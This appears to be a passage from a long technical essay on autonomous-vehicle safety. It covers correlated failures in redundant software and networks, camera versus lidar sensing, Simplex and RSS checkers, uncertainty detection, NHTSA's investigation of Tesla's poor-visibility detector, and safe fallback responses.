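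Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

The students hadn't copied one another, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they make is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of those cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

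A second program was still well worth having. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while the average pair failed together on about 13. If their failures had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.4. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming can work but may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They also warned that their result might not extend to other problems, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

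### A second network

Separately trained networks may have more in common than separate programmers do, because they learn from similar pictures. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny colour photographs. When both networks had the same design and training pictures, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Changing only the design had almost no effect on the correlation. Giving each network its own training pictures lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.66 for photographs, and changing everything at once lowered it no further.

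If two driving networks each missed once in 10,000 encounters and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss in the same encounter about six times in 100,000. Adding the second network would therefore remove only about 40 percent of the misses. This figure is illustrative because the separately trained networks got about one letter in ten and one photograph in three wrong, and the rare errors of much better networks may be correlated differently.

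The researchers also sorted the pictures by how uncertain the networks were. Among the most uncertain eighth, the correlation between errors fell to about 0.25 for the most different pairs. Among the most confident eighth it was nearly 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the labels, but the second network helped least when the first was confident, which is when a checker is most valuable.

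Training the networks to make different errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

In a test closer to driving, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven object detectors on images from a simulator, counting both misses and false detections. One small detector from the widely used YOLO family got about 19 percent of the objects wrong. Adding an older YOLO detector left about 16 percent that both got wrong, while adding FCOS, which has a different design, left about 8 percent. Giving the original detector images from five cameras, set 30 centimetres apart, left about 10 percent.

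Design mattered here, unlike in the letter experiment, though the detectors may also have differed in other ways. A different design did not guarantee fewer shared errors, since the pair that shared the most combined a YOLO model with SSD, which is from outside the YOLO family. A developer therefore has to measure the overlap for the pair it plans to use.

The correlation is highest when a model checks itself. If a monitor looks for danger only in a network's own list of objects, it misses every car that the network misses, so the correlation is 1 for that kind of error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a related argument about software security, where one generative model may write code, review it and attack it. A flaw that the model tends to write into code is also one that it tends to miss in review and testing. A carmaker that used one language model to write both its emergency-braking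 code and the tests for that code would have the same problem, even if the code contained no learned model.

### A different sensor

Cameras, radar and lidar respond to different physical properties, so they ought to share fewer causes of failure. The best recent measurement comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on the same recorded drives and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each found.

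The camera and lidar networks both missed the same 31 percent of the objects. If their misses were independent, their separate miss rates would put that figure at about 21 percent. Many of these objects were far away, where both sensors get less information, so the figures for nearby objects are a fairer test. Within 10 metres, the camera network missed 18.7 percent of objects, the lidar network missed 15.6 percent, and both missed the same 5.2 percent. If the misses were independent, that last figure would be 2.9 percent.

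Adding lidar to the camera therefore cut nearby misses by a factor of 3.6. If the two sensors had failed independently, the factor would have been 6.4. The correlation between their failures was about 0.16, well below the 0.6 for the letter and photograph networks, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. If 0.16 also held for two channels that each miss once in 10,000 encounters, the pair would miss about one-sixth as often as one channel, compared with one ten-thousandth as often if their failures were independent.

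These miss rates are much higher than a good commercial system's would be. The researchers used off-the-shelf research networks and counted an object as missed if the network placed it too far from its true position, which raises the miss rate for cameras because they have to estimate distance. A production car also combines many frames. For these reasons, the overlap between the misses is more informative than the miss rates.

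The share of objects that only the camera found was 16.8 percent for traffic cones and 2.9 percent for trucks, so lidar is a weaker check for small objects. Both networks missed 46 percent of bicycles. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera networks and three lidar networks on pedestrians. The camera networks depended more on distance and apparent size, while the lidar networks did better when the pedestrian was moving. The three camera networks were sensitive to much the same factors, which is another reason to doubt that a second camera network adds much.

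*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that radar and lidar, the obvious sensors to pair with a camera, can both miss a stationary object such as the broken-down car on the motorway, because their algorithms sometimes can't easily separate it from the background. A channel that combines the two might then provide much less than two independent checks. The framework concludes that using different physical principles can reduce such common causes of failure but can't eliminate them.

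### Should a car rely on cameras alone?

Tesla relies on cameras alone, and serious arguments support that choice. People drive mainly by sight, and road builders design signs, signals and lane markings to be seen. Lidar can't tell a red light from a green one, so a driverless car needs excellent cameras whatever other sensors it has. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, which gives the company more driving data and could let more people afford the technology.

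Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when they disagree with the cameras the software has to choose which reading to use. Extra sensors do make the car less safe if it brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, because it then fails whenever either one misses. Two independent channels that each miss once in 10,000 encounters would together fail nearly twice in 10,000.

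If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but stops needlessly more often. Two channels that each cause one false stop per 1,000 kilometres will together cause about one per 500 kilometres. Combining the outputs badly can waste all the extra information. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, five detectors that all had to agree scored lower on a standard accuracy measure than the first detector alone.

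Still, a camera-only car avoids such disagreements only because it has no other sensor to reveal the camera's mistakes. Disagreement is useful if the car responds sensibly. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a case in which radar detects an obstacle ahead that the camera misses. A system that gives priority to the camera may discard the radar's detection as false, but comparing the two sensors' outputs over time and space may show that the radar is right. If the comparison doesn't settle the question, the car should slow down or brake, as it would for any other uncertain obstacle.

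Self-driving cars need cameras, but cameras alone may not be enough. Human drivers hit unlit cars at night, and a system that relies on cameras shares some of the failures of human sight. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility. Waymo's good record with mixed sensors is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the lidar contributes, because Waymo also uses different software, detailed maps and its own operating limits.

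For a driverless car on a fast road, camera-only sensing looks hard to justify at present. Under the test for refusing a dependency, it should be refused unless there is good evidence that dangerous misses are rare enough. Cameras alone are easier to justify at low speeds, where the car has more time to detect whatever is ahead.

Mixing sensor types doesn't guarantee independent failures either. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, rather than by the number of sensors. A car with cameras, radar and lidar can still read a traffic light only with its cameras. And if one network merges the data from all three sensors, they may amount to a single channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a network designed to use all three may perform badly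 when mud covers the camera. It proposes two channels that could each keep the car safe alone, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. This design is better in principle, although the second channel would need help at traffic lights and both channels might be poor at detecting stationary objects.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

A checker doesn't have to drive as well as the model it checks. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered an arrangement called Simplex, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify stands behind a capable one that they can't. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, extend it to driverless cars. In outline, it works like this:

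1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding 30 metres per second.
2. A monitor works out whether the simple controller could still bring the car to a safe stop afterwards.
3. If it could, the car carries out the proposed action.
4. If it couldn't, a switch hands control to the simple controller, which brakes.

The car has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. A car that needs 75 metres to stop has to switch before it is 75 metres from the obstacle.

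The original Simplex protects against bad control decisions, but it doesn't help if the monitor receives wrong information about the road. An earlier design by the same group, Perception Simplex, therefore gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which groups lidar points by conventional geometry and needs no training. The researchers derived conditions under which this detector is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. An obstacle *x* metres away has to be at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm.

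This condition also limits the vehicle's speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The detector is certain to find a car 1.4 metres tall from 120 metres away, but a box half a metre tall only from 30 metres. If the vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and we ignore reaction time, it can stop in time at speeds up to about 38 metres per second for the car, but only 19 for the box. The speed limit therefore depends on the smallest obstacle the guarantee should cover, which someone has to decide.

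Perception Simplex is also very cautious. It has no information about lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for an obstacle in the next lane. In ten simulated runs with such an obstacle, the car finished its route once. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer lane positions from the learned model. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. The car then finished seven runs out of ten, and neither version hit anything.

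The researchers also put an obstacle in the car's own lane and made the learned model behave as if the road were clear. The model alone crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex versions stopped every time. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the planner the obstacle's position so that it could try to plan a way round, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. These tests show that the mechanism works against the fault it was built for. The main tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and none included a lane-detection error.

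### What the Simplex theorem assumes

Under the main theorem about using lane information, a failure of the learned obstacle detector can't make the car act unsafely if the lane detector is correct. The theorem also assumes that the monitor never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action is always available, and that all the sensors work. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it leaves out a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

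Perception Simplex also assumes that the safety layer never fails under the conditions that the proof covers. Bansal and colleagues formally drop this assumption for the new design, because wrong lane information could now mislead the safety layer. But their theorem still gives a failure probability of exactly zero when the lane information is correct. That follows only if nothing but wrong lane information can make the safety layer fail, so most of the old assumption remains.

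A car that loses track of its lane is in danger anyway, so the paper argues that assuming correct lane detection adds little risk. But the new link makes the outcome worse when the learned model misses a stopped car and also places the lane boundary on the wrong side of it. Perception Simplex would still brake, because it doesn't use lanes, while Synergistic Simplex might treat the stopped car as being in the next lane and only ease off.

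Suppose both detectors are wrong. In this invented example, the lane error alone has a 20 percent chance of causing unsafe driving and a 50 percent chance of misleading the safety layer. A missed obstacle that goes unchecked has a 90 percent chance of causing unsafe driving. With these numbers, the paper's equations give a 92 percent chance of unsafe driving with no safety layer, 20 percent with Perception Simplex and 56 percent with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is fair only if the two detectors seldom fail together.

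Lane detection and obstacle detection may well fail together, because one network did both in the experiment. The paper calls two functions independent if neither one's output feeds into the other, but this doesn't rule out a common cause of failure, such as glare or a gap in the training data. The researchers prove that the safety layer must not use anything that feeds the learned obstacle detector, since one fault could then make both fail. Their own design has this problem because both layers use lidar data, and they deal with it by assuming that sensors don't fail.

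Simplex still looks like one of the better ways to check a learned model, because the geometric detector doesn't use the network's training data or labels. A carmaker could keep more of that independence by letting lane information soften the braking only when it matches a separate source, such as a map.

### A safe-distance rule, and the car it doesn't know about

Another kind of checker tests the planned driving against explicit rules. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, published in 2017. Its rule for following another car assumes a bad but plausible sequence of events. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The gap must be large enough that they still don't touch:

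*d* = *v*ᵣ*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*ᵣ + *at*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*ₗ² / 2*b*ₗ

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₗ are the speeds of the rear and lead cars, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b*ᵣ is its minimum braking and *b*ₗ is the lead car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds. It covers 15.4 metres in that time and reaches 31.5 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs another 124 metres to stop. The lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 56.3 metres, so the required gap is about 83 metres.

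The result depends heavily on the braking assumptions. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 instead of 4, the required gap falls to about 42 metres. A company that chooses optimistic numbers can therefore comply with the formula while its cars still follow quite closely. An outside reviewer should ask where the numbers came from and whether they hold on a wet road. These questions are much easier to ask about an explicit rule than about a distance that a network has learned to keep.

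The rule also depends on what the perception system reports. If the car ahead is stationary, its speed is zero, so the last term disappears and the required gap rises to about 139 metres. If the network detects the broken-down car but estimates its speed at 30 metres per second, the rule gives a gap of 83 metres, which is 56 metres too short.

If the network doesn't detect the stopped car, there is no speed or distance to put into the formula, so the checker can approve driving into the car at full speed even though its arithmetic is correct. RSS calls for caution where visibility is limited, for example when a parked van could be hiding a child, but it doesn't cover a car in plain view that the software has failed to recognise. To catch that error, the checker needs obstacle reports from a source other than the network it is checking, such as the geometric lidar detector in Perception Simplex.

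## Make the car notice when it cannot see or does not know

A second obstacle detector helps only while it can still detect obstacles. Thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and both detectors may miss an object that none of their designers anticipated. A car therefore also needs to recognize when its perception of the road has become unreliable, early enough to slow down or alert the driver before it reaches something it has missed.

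### Three ways to miss the same car

The system might fail to recognise the unlit car stopped on the motorway for three different reasons. The sensor may be degraded, as when low sun washes out the camera image so badly that the car's outline isn't in it and no network could recover it. The input may be unfamiliar, as when the image is sharp but the car is lying on its roof and the training data contained no overturned cars. Or the model may be wrong about a familiar input, as when the image is sharp and the car is an ordinary dark saloon like thousands in the training data, but the network classifies it as a shadow.

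Cleaning the lens helps only in the first case, and collecting pictures of overturned cars helps only in the second. The third may need a different network or a second channel.

Staying within the operating limits, such as approved roads and weather, doesn't rule out any of them. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain this with traffic signs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. If a car built for Europe meets a Chinese sign, it has left its operating limits. A rare European sign is within the limits, but the model may not have learned it if it appears in only a few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

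Hodge and colleagues treat sensor faults and unexpected weather as causes of the same statistical change, a "covariate shift", in which the distribution of the inputs, *p*(*x*), changes but the correct answer for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. A dirty lens also makes images unlike the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar input may pick it up, though it usually won't show which problem triggered it. Such a detector would not catch the misjudged saloon, because nothing about that input was unfamiliar.

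### Why confidence stays high

The obvious place to look for a sign of trouble is the network's own confidence. A classification network computes a score *z* for each category it knows and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives the leading category 73 percent, and a gap of 4 gives it 98 percent. According to *Playing it safe with machine learning*, an overview from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, ever larger networks gather more evidence for each possible answer, and the exponential then gives the leading answer a disproportionately high probability. Training also tends to widen the gaps, because a network that already labels its training examples correctly can still reduce its loss that way. When the network then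 misjudges an ordinary car, the wrong answer often has a wide lead too.

As an example of an unfamiliar input, Fraunhofer IKS describes an elephant shown to a network that knows only cats and dogs. The two probabilities must add up to 100 percent, whatever is in the picture. A real dog might score 12 for dog and 2 for cat, while the elephant scores 5 and 1 because it matches far fewer of the patterns the network has learned. The elephant's gap of 4 is still enough to produce "dog" with 98 percent confidence. The conversion to probabilities depends only on the gap between the scores, so it discards the low total that might have revealed that the input was unfamiliar.

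An object detector typically gives confidence scores only to the objects it reports. If glare degrades the image so much that the detector misses a stopped car, there is no low score to prompt the vehicle to slow down.

### Calibrated overall, wrong in fog

Developers can at least check whether the network's probabilities are accurate on average. They take labelled examples held out of training, group the outputs into bands by probability, and count how often the network was right in each band. If it was right 90 percent of the time in the 99 percent band, it is overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single number before the softmax step. Developers choose the number that makes the probabilities best fit the held-out examples. If the number is 2, a gap of 4 between two scores becomes a gap of 2, and a probability of 98 percent becomes 88 percent.

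This takes little compute and never changes which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. But the model still labels the elephant a dog, now with 88 percent confidence, which is too high to be much of a warning.

Calibration also depends on the mix of conditions in the held-out examples. Suppose a network rates the road ahead as clear, with 99 percent confidence, in 100,000 images taken in good visibility and 1,000 taken in fog. It is right 99.5 percent of the time in good visibility but only 49.5 percent of the time in fog. Overall it is right in 99,995 cases out of 101,000, or 99.0 percent, so its calibration looks perfect even though its confidence in fog is far too high.

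The remedy is to check calibration separately in fog, glare, dust and darkness. This requires labelled examples of each condition, and the car then has to detect which condition it is in to use the right set of results.

### Several networks and their disagreements

Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps distinguish an ambiguous image from a gap in the training data, which a single network's probability can't do. If ten networks all put the chance of a pedestrian at 50 percent, the image itself is probably ambiguous, perhaps because a van half hides the figure. If five say 95 percent and five say 5, the average is the same, but the training data evidently wasn't enough to settle the answer, and training on more similar images might help.

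This method fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer, which Gottschalk and colleagues found was nearly the norm when a network was confidently wrong. If all ten networks get the same washed-out image, they may all classify the road as empty. Running ten networks also takes roughly ten times as much computing as running one, and the car has half a second to react.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

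A network could in principle have an extra category for "unknown", but it would have to learn the patterns of everything its developers had left out. Fraunhofer IKS considers two other approaches more promising. One records which of the network's artificial neurons are active on the training pictures, and raises an alarm if the pattern of active neurons while driving differs too much. The other trains a second network to compress a picture into a very simple description and rebuild the picture from it. This second network rebuilds familiar things fairly well but makes larger errors on new ones.

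The rebuilding method can miss distant objects. An object 40 pixels wide and 25 high covers 1,000 of the roughly two million pixels in a high-definition frame, so even if the network rebuilds it very badly, the average error over the frame barely changes. Checking small patches separately helps, but each frame then has thousands of patches that can each set off a false alarm. Some networks also rebuild novel objects quite well because they share edges and textures with familiar ones, as an overturned car does with an upright one.

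Every such detector needs an alarm threshold. Developers can set it so that, say, 1 percent of familiar images trigger an alarm. They can't set it by the share of unfamiliar objects the detector catches, because that would require a representative sample of things nobody thought to collect. A detector that catches every elephant in a test may still miss overturned cars, and it may raise an alarm at a new style of billboard, which is unfamiliar but harmless.

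Software can detect degraded sensors more directly. It can measure an image's contrast, count the pixels saturated by glare, or measure how far ahead the camera can still find lane markings. These checks don't require a list of everything that might be on the road, so sensor degradation is the easiest of the three problems to make progress on.

### A margin with a guarantee

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's output so that the truth falls inside it at a chosen rate. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its developers take 999 held-out cases with known distances and, in each, subtract the true distance from the network's estimate to get the error. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th, say 12 metres. On the road, the car subtracts 12 metres from every estimate, so it treats an estimate of 80 metres as 68.

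With *n* held-out cases and a permitted error rate *α*, the margin *q* is the *k*th smallest error, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The coverage guarantee is then:

P(true distance ≥ estimate − *q*) ≥ 1 − *α*

If the order of the cases carries no information, the new case's error is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks when it is sorted with the 999 old ones. It therefore has a 99 percent chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case it is no larger than *q*. This proof holds however good or bad the network is, but a worse network gets a bigger margin.

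The condition about order, called exchangeability, is that the old and new cases together would be equally probable in any sequence. This is doubtful on the road. If the developers collected their cases in a dry summer, errors on a foggy November morning may nearly all be larger than the old ones, so a new error is much more likely to rank near the top. Frames from one drive are also nearly identical, so 999 frames might contain only 30 different vehicles. A software update changes the errors too, so the old ones are a poor guide until someone repeats the measurements. Hodge and colleagues describe a slightly stronger version of the assumption, that training, testing and road data all come independently from one distribution, and note that developers often make it.

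Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 1 percent of encounters happen in fog, the margin could be too small in every one of them and the 99 percent guarantee would still hold. A rate of 99 percent is also low for a life-critical estimate. To promise an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the developers need at least 9,999 cases to set the margin. With exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error among them, so a single mislabelled case could determine it.

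Statisticians have partial repairs for conformal margins when conditions are unusual. Developers can compute a separate margin for fog, provided the car can tell that it is in fog. They can give more weight to old cases that resemble present conditions, if they can estimate the resemblance. The car can also widen its margin after a run of errors, which works for distances because it learns the true distance as it gets closer. None of these repairs helps when the network fails to detect another vehicle, because there is no estimate to put a margin around. Conformal margins are a sound replacement for guesswork about vehicles the model has recognised in ordinary conditions, but they should not be used to decide whether conditions are ordinary.

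### Tesla's degradation detector

A federal investigation of Tesla shows how one detector of poor visibility performed in crashes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is partial automation, so the driver must take over when visibility is too poor for the cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began moving from cameras plus radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

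On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to the regulator, NHTSA, on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) listed four crashes, including the fatal one, in which cars had entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions.

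On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the detector either did not notice that the cameras were impaired or warned the driver too late to react. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

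Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the updated detector "may have affected" three of them had it been installed. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Tesla had told regulators the update would have prevented those three, a much stronger claim than the one in the regulator's document. Tesla's analysis gives no reason to think the update would have changed the other six. The agency is concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated".

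We can't tell from nine crashes among three million cars whether camera-only Teslas crash more often than Teslas with radar did, because there is no comparison of miles driven in fog. We also can't tell how often the detector fails, because if it gave a timely warning and the driver slowed down, there was probably no crash to investigate. There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

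The crashes show that the detector can fail at the same time as the obstacle recognition it is meant to back up. By the earlier test for refusing a dependency, that makes this one harmful whenever the driver hasn't noticed the poor visibility unaided. The shared cameras are not necessarily at fault, since an image full of glare is good evidence of glare. But the detector appears to be a learned model too, because NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the size of its training sets and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in them. If there were few such examples, the detector would have the same weakness as the network it monitors.

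### Tesla's answer, and where the case stands

In an August 2025 post quoted by Teslarati, Musk wrote that Tesla had turned off its own radars to increase safety. In private messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would beat vision alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widespread. Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

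The company has also announced technical fixes. On an earnings call in April 2025 it described a "direct photon-counting" capability, which NHTSA summarises as a claim to eliminate degradation from glare. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated detector or which cars had it. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began distributing in November, is meant to adapt its speed better to bad weather, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*. Tesla claims that a new vision component improves the rate of safety-critical interventions 25-fold, but has not disclosed how it calculated the figure. Better speed adaptation is the right kind of fix, if it works, because it doesn't depend on the driver reacting.

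In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due on 12 August. It asked how long the detector takes to recognise poor visibility and how long after that it alerts the driver. It also asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title.

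Other requests concern what drivers had been led to expect. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk had posted that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes either statement has little reason to take over when fog sets in. According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to act themselves.

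NHTSA's engineering analysis EA26002 appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall, closing document or public reply from Tesla. Such an analysis is usually the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. Any reply from Tesla may stay confidential. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier answer, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists.

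### How fast to drive in fog

A car that can measure how far it sees can choose a speed at which it could still stop. The distance it needs is the distance it covers before braking starts plus the distance it covers while braking:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b*

Here *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time and *b* is deceleration. Solving for the highest safe speed gives *v* = √(*b*²*t*² + 2*bd*) − *bt*.

Suppose the car can see 60 metres and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A system that reacts in 0.5 seconds can drive at up to about 26 metres per second (92 km/h) and still stop within that distance. If a driver must respond instead and needs 2.72 seconds, a typical takeover time in experiments, the limit is about 16 metres per second (56 km/h). At 26 metres per second, the car would travel about 70 metres before that driver touched the brake, so it would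 hit a stopped car 60 metres away at full speed.

So the safe speed depends on who is supposed to catch the error. The limit of 26 metres per second applies if the model recognises the obstacle as soon as it comes into view. A partially automated car that relies on the driver to correct a missed obstacle should keep to the driver's limit, even though the car itself reacts much faster. For a driver who needs 5 seconds, that limit is about 10 metres per second.

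Fog often comes with wet roads. If the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the two limits drop from 26 to 20 and from 16 to about 14 metres per second. The distance in the formula must also be the distance at which the network, or the driver, reliably recognises an obstacle. If a person could make out a car at 60 metres but the network can recognise it only within 40, the system's limit on a dry road is about 20 metres per second.

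The car must reach the lower speed before the fog begins. Slowing from 30 metres per second to 16 at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared takes about 160 metres. If the car leaves the braking to the driver, it travels another 80 metres while the driver responds, so the alert must come about 240 metres before the edge of the fog. A detector that reacts only once fog has degraded the camera images can't give that much warning, but weather reports or warnings from vehicles further ahead might.

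This kind of speed limit covers only the first of the three problems. In clear weather the camera may see 200 metres of road with an overturned car in plain view, and the formula then permits a speed at which failing to detect it would be fatal.

### When a warning counts as a safeguard

At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 146 metres. An alert about a stationary obstacle therefore has to come at least 4.9 seconds before the car would reach it. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, neither a driver nor a camera can detect an obstacle 146 metres away. At that speed, a warning triggered by detecting the obstacle will come too late, however good the software is. The car has to warn the driver about the poor visibility itself, even though the road ahead may be empty.

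The driver also has to notice the warning and know what to do. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still recognised the need to intervene. A silent yellow message may be adequate if the car is already slowing down, but if the car holds its speed, the detector's warning leads to braking only if the driver happens to glance at the screen.

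A warning should count as a safeguard only if the manufacturer can show that it usually comes early enough for a driver who reacts slowly to slow to a safe speed, and that drivers do so. Otherwise, the car has to slow down by itself, as a driverless car always must.

False alarms are the main argument against making such detectors more sensitive. Suppose visibility is dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and a detector catches 95 percent of those minutes but also goes off in 1 percent of the safe ones. In 100,000 minutes it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. Someone who drives an hour a day gets a false alarm about every other day and may soon stop reacting to alarms. Suppose the developers then raise the threshold, which cuts the false alarms to 100 but means the detector catches only 70 percent of the dangerous minutes. About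 four alarms in ten are now correct, but the detector misses 30 dangerous minutes instead of 5.

False braking is worse than a false chime because it can cause a crash. Hundreds of drivers complained to the regulator about "phantom braking" in camera-only Teslas, according to TFLcar's *Tesla Removes Radar Sensors From The New Model S And Model X*. The same article mentions a similar investigation of 1.7 million Hondas with both radar and cameras, so the problem isn't limited to camera-only cars. False braking gives every maker a motive to make its software less sensitive. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list each change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and to state whether the system missed more real hazards as a result.

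Slowing is less disruptive than stopping, so the car can ease off the accelerator and leave a longer gap on weak evidence of fog, with the chime reserved for stronger evidence and hard braking for an obstacle. Driving 10 kilometres at 16 metres per second instead of 26 takes about four minutes longer. Slowing also adds some risk from faster traffic behind, which is a reason to slow gradually and switch on the rear fog lights, but on most roads drivers can tolerate far more errors from a detector that slows the car than from one that sounds an alarm.

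## Give the car a safe response that needs no outside help

Slowing down helps with fog that soon clears. But if the fog thickens, a camera fails or the road ahead is under water, normal automated driving has to end, and in a driverless car nobody on board can take over. The car's response is called its fallback. SAE's standard calls the result a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue, and regulators use the term too. A Level 4 car has to reach that condition by itself.

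The definition doesn't specify how safe the stop must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the standard to add a minimum. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help belongs at Level 4. A car that just pauses in a live lane, as no human driver would, is arguably only Level 3.

### Four responses and what they need

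| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and keep driving | Brakes, and sensing at least as far as the car needs to stop | Faster traffic behind |
| Carry on with reduced capability, perhaps to the next exit | Steering, brakes, power and the remaining sensors, for several minutes | Another failure on the way |
| Leave the road for a shoulder, bay or side street | Steering, brakes, and sensing to the side and rear, for perhaps half a minute | The space is too small, or someone is in it |
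| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and a few seconds of power | Traffic behind, and everyone the car blocks |

Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, so designers are tempted to use it for everything. The hard stop from 30 metres per second in the earlier examples takes 75 metres and only 5 seconds. Even if every forward sensor fails just after detecting 150 metres of clear road, braking from the same speed at 3 metres per second squared would stop the car within that stretch, provided nothing moves into it during the ten seconds the stop takes. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would take 225 metres, which is 75 metres beyond the road the sensors had detected.

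Driving to an exit 3 kilometres away can be safer than stopping in the lane, even though at 15 metres per second it takes 200 seconds, 40 times as long as the hard stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another vehicle hits one in every 1,000 cars that stop in a motorway lane. If the car's remaining equipment fails once in 10,000 hours, and every such failure causes a crash, about one in 180,000 drives to the exit ends in a crash. Stopping in the lane becomes safer only if the remaining equipment is now likely to fail more than once in about 55 hours. A burning battery could make it that unreliable, but a dirty side camera wouldn't.

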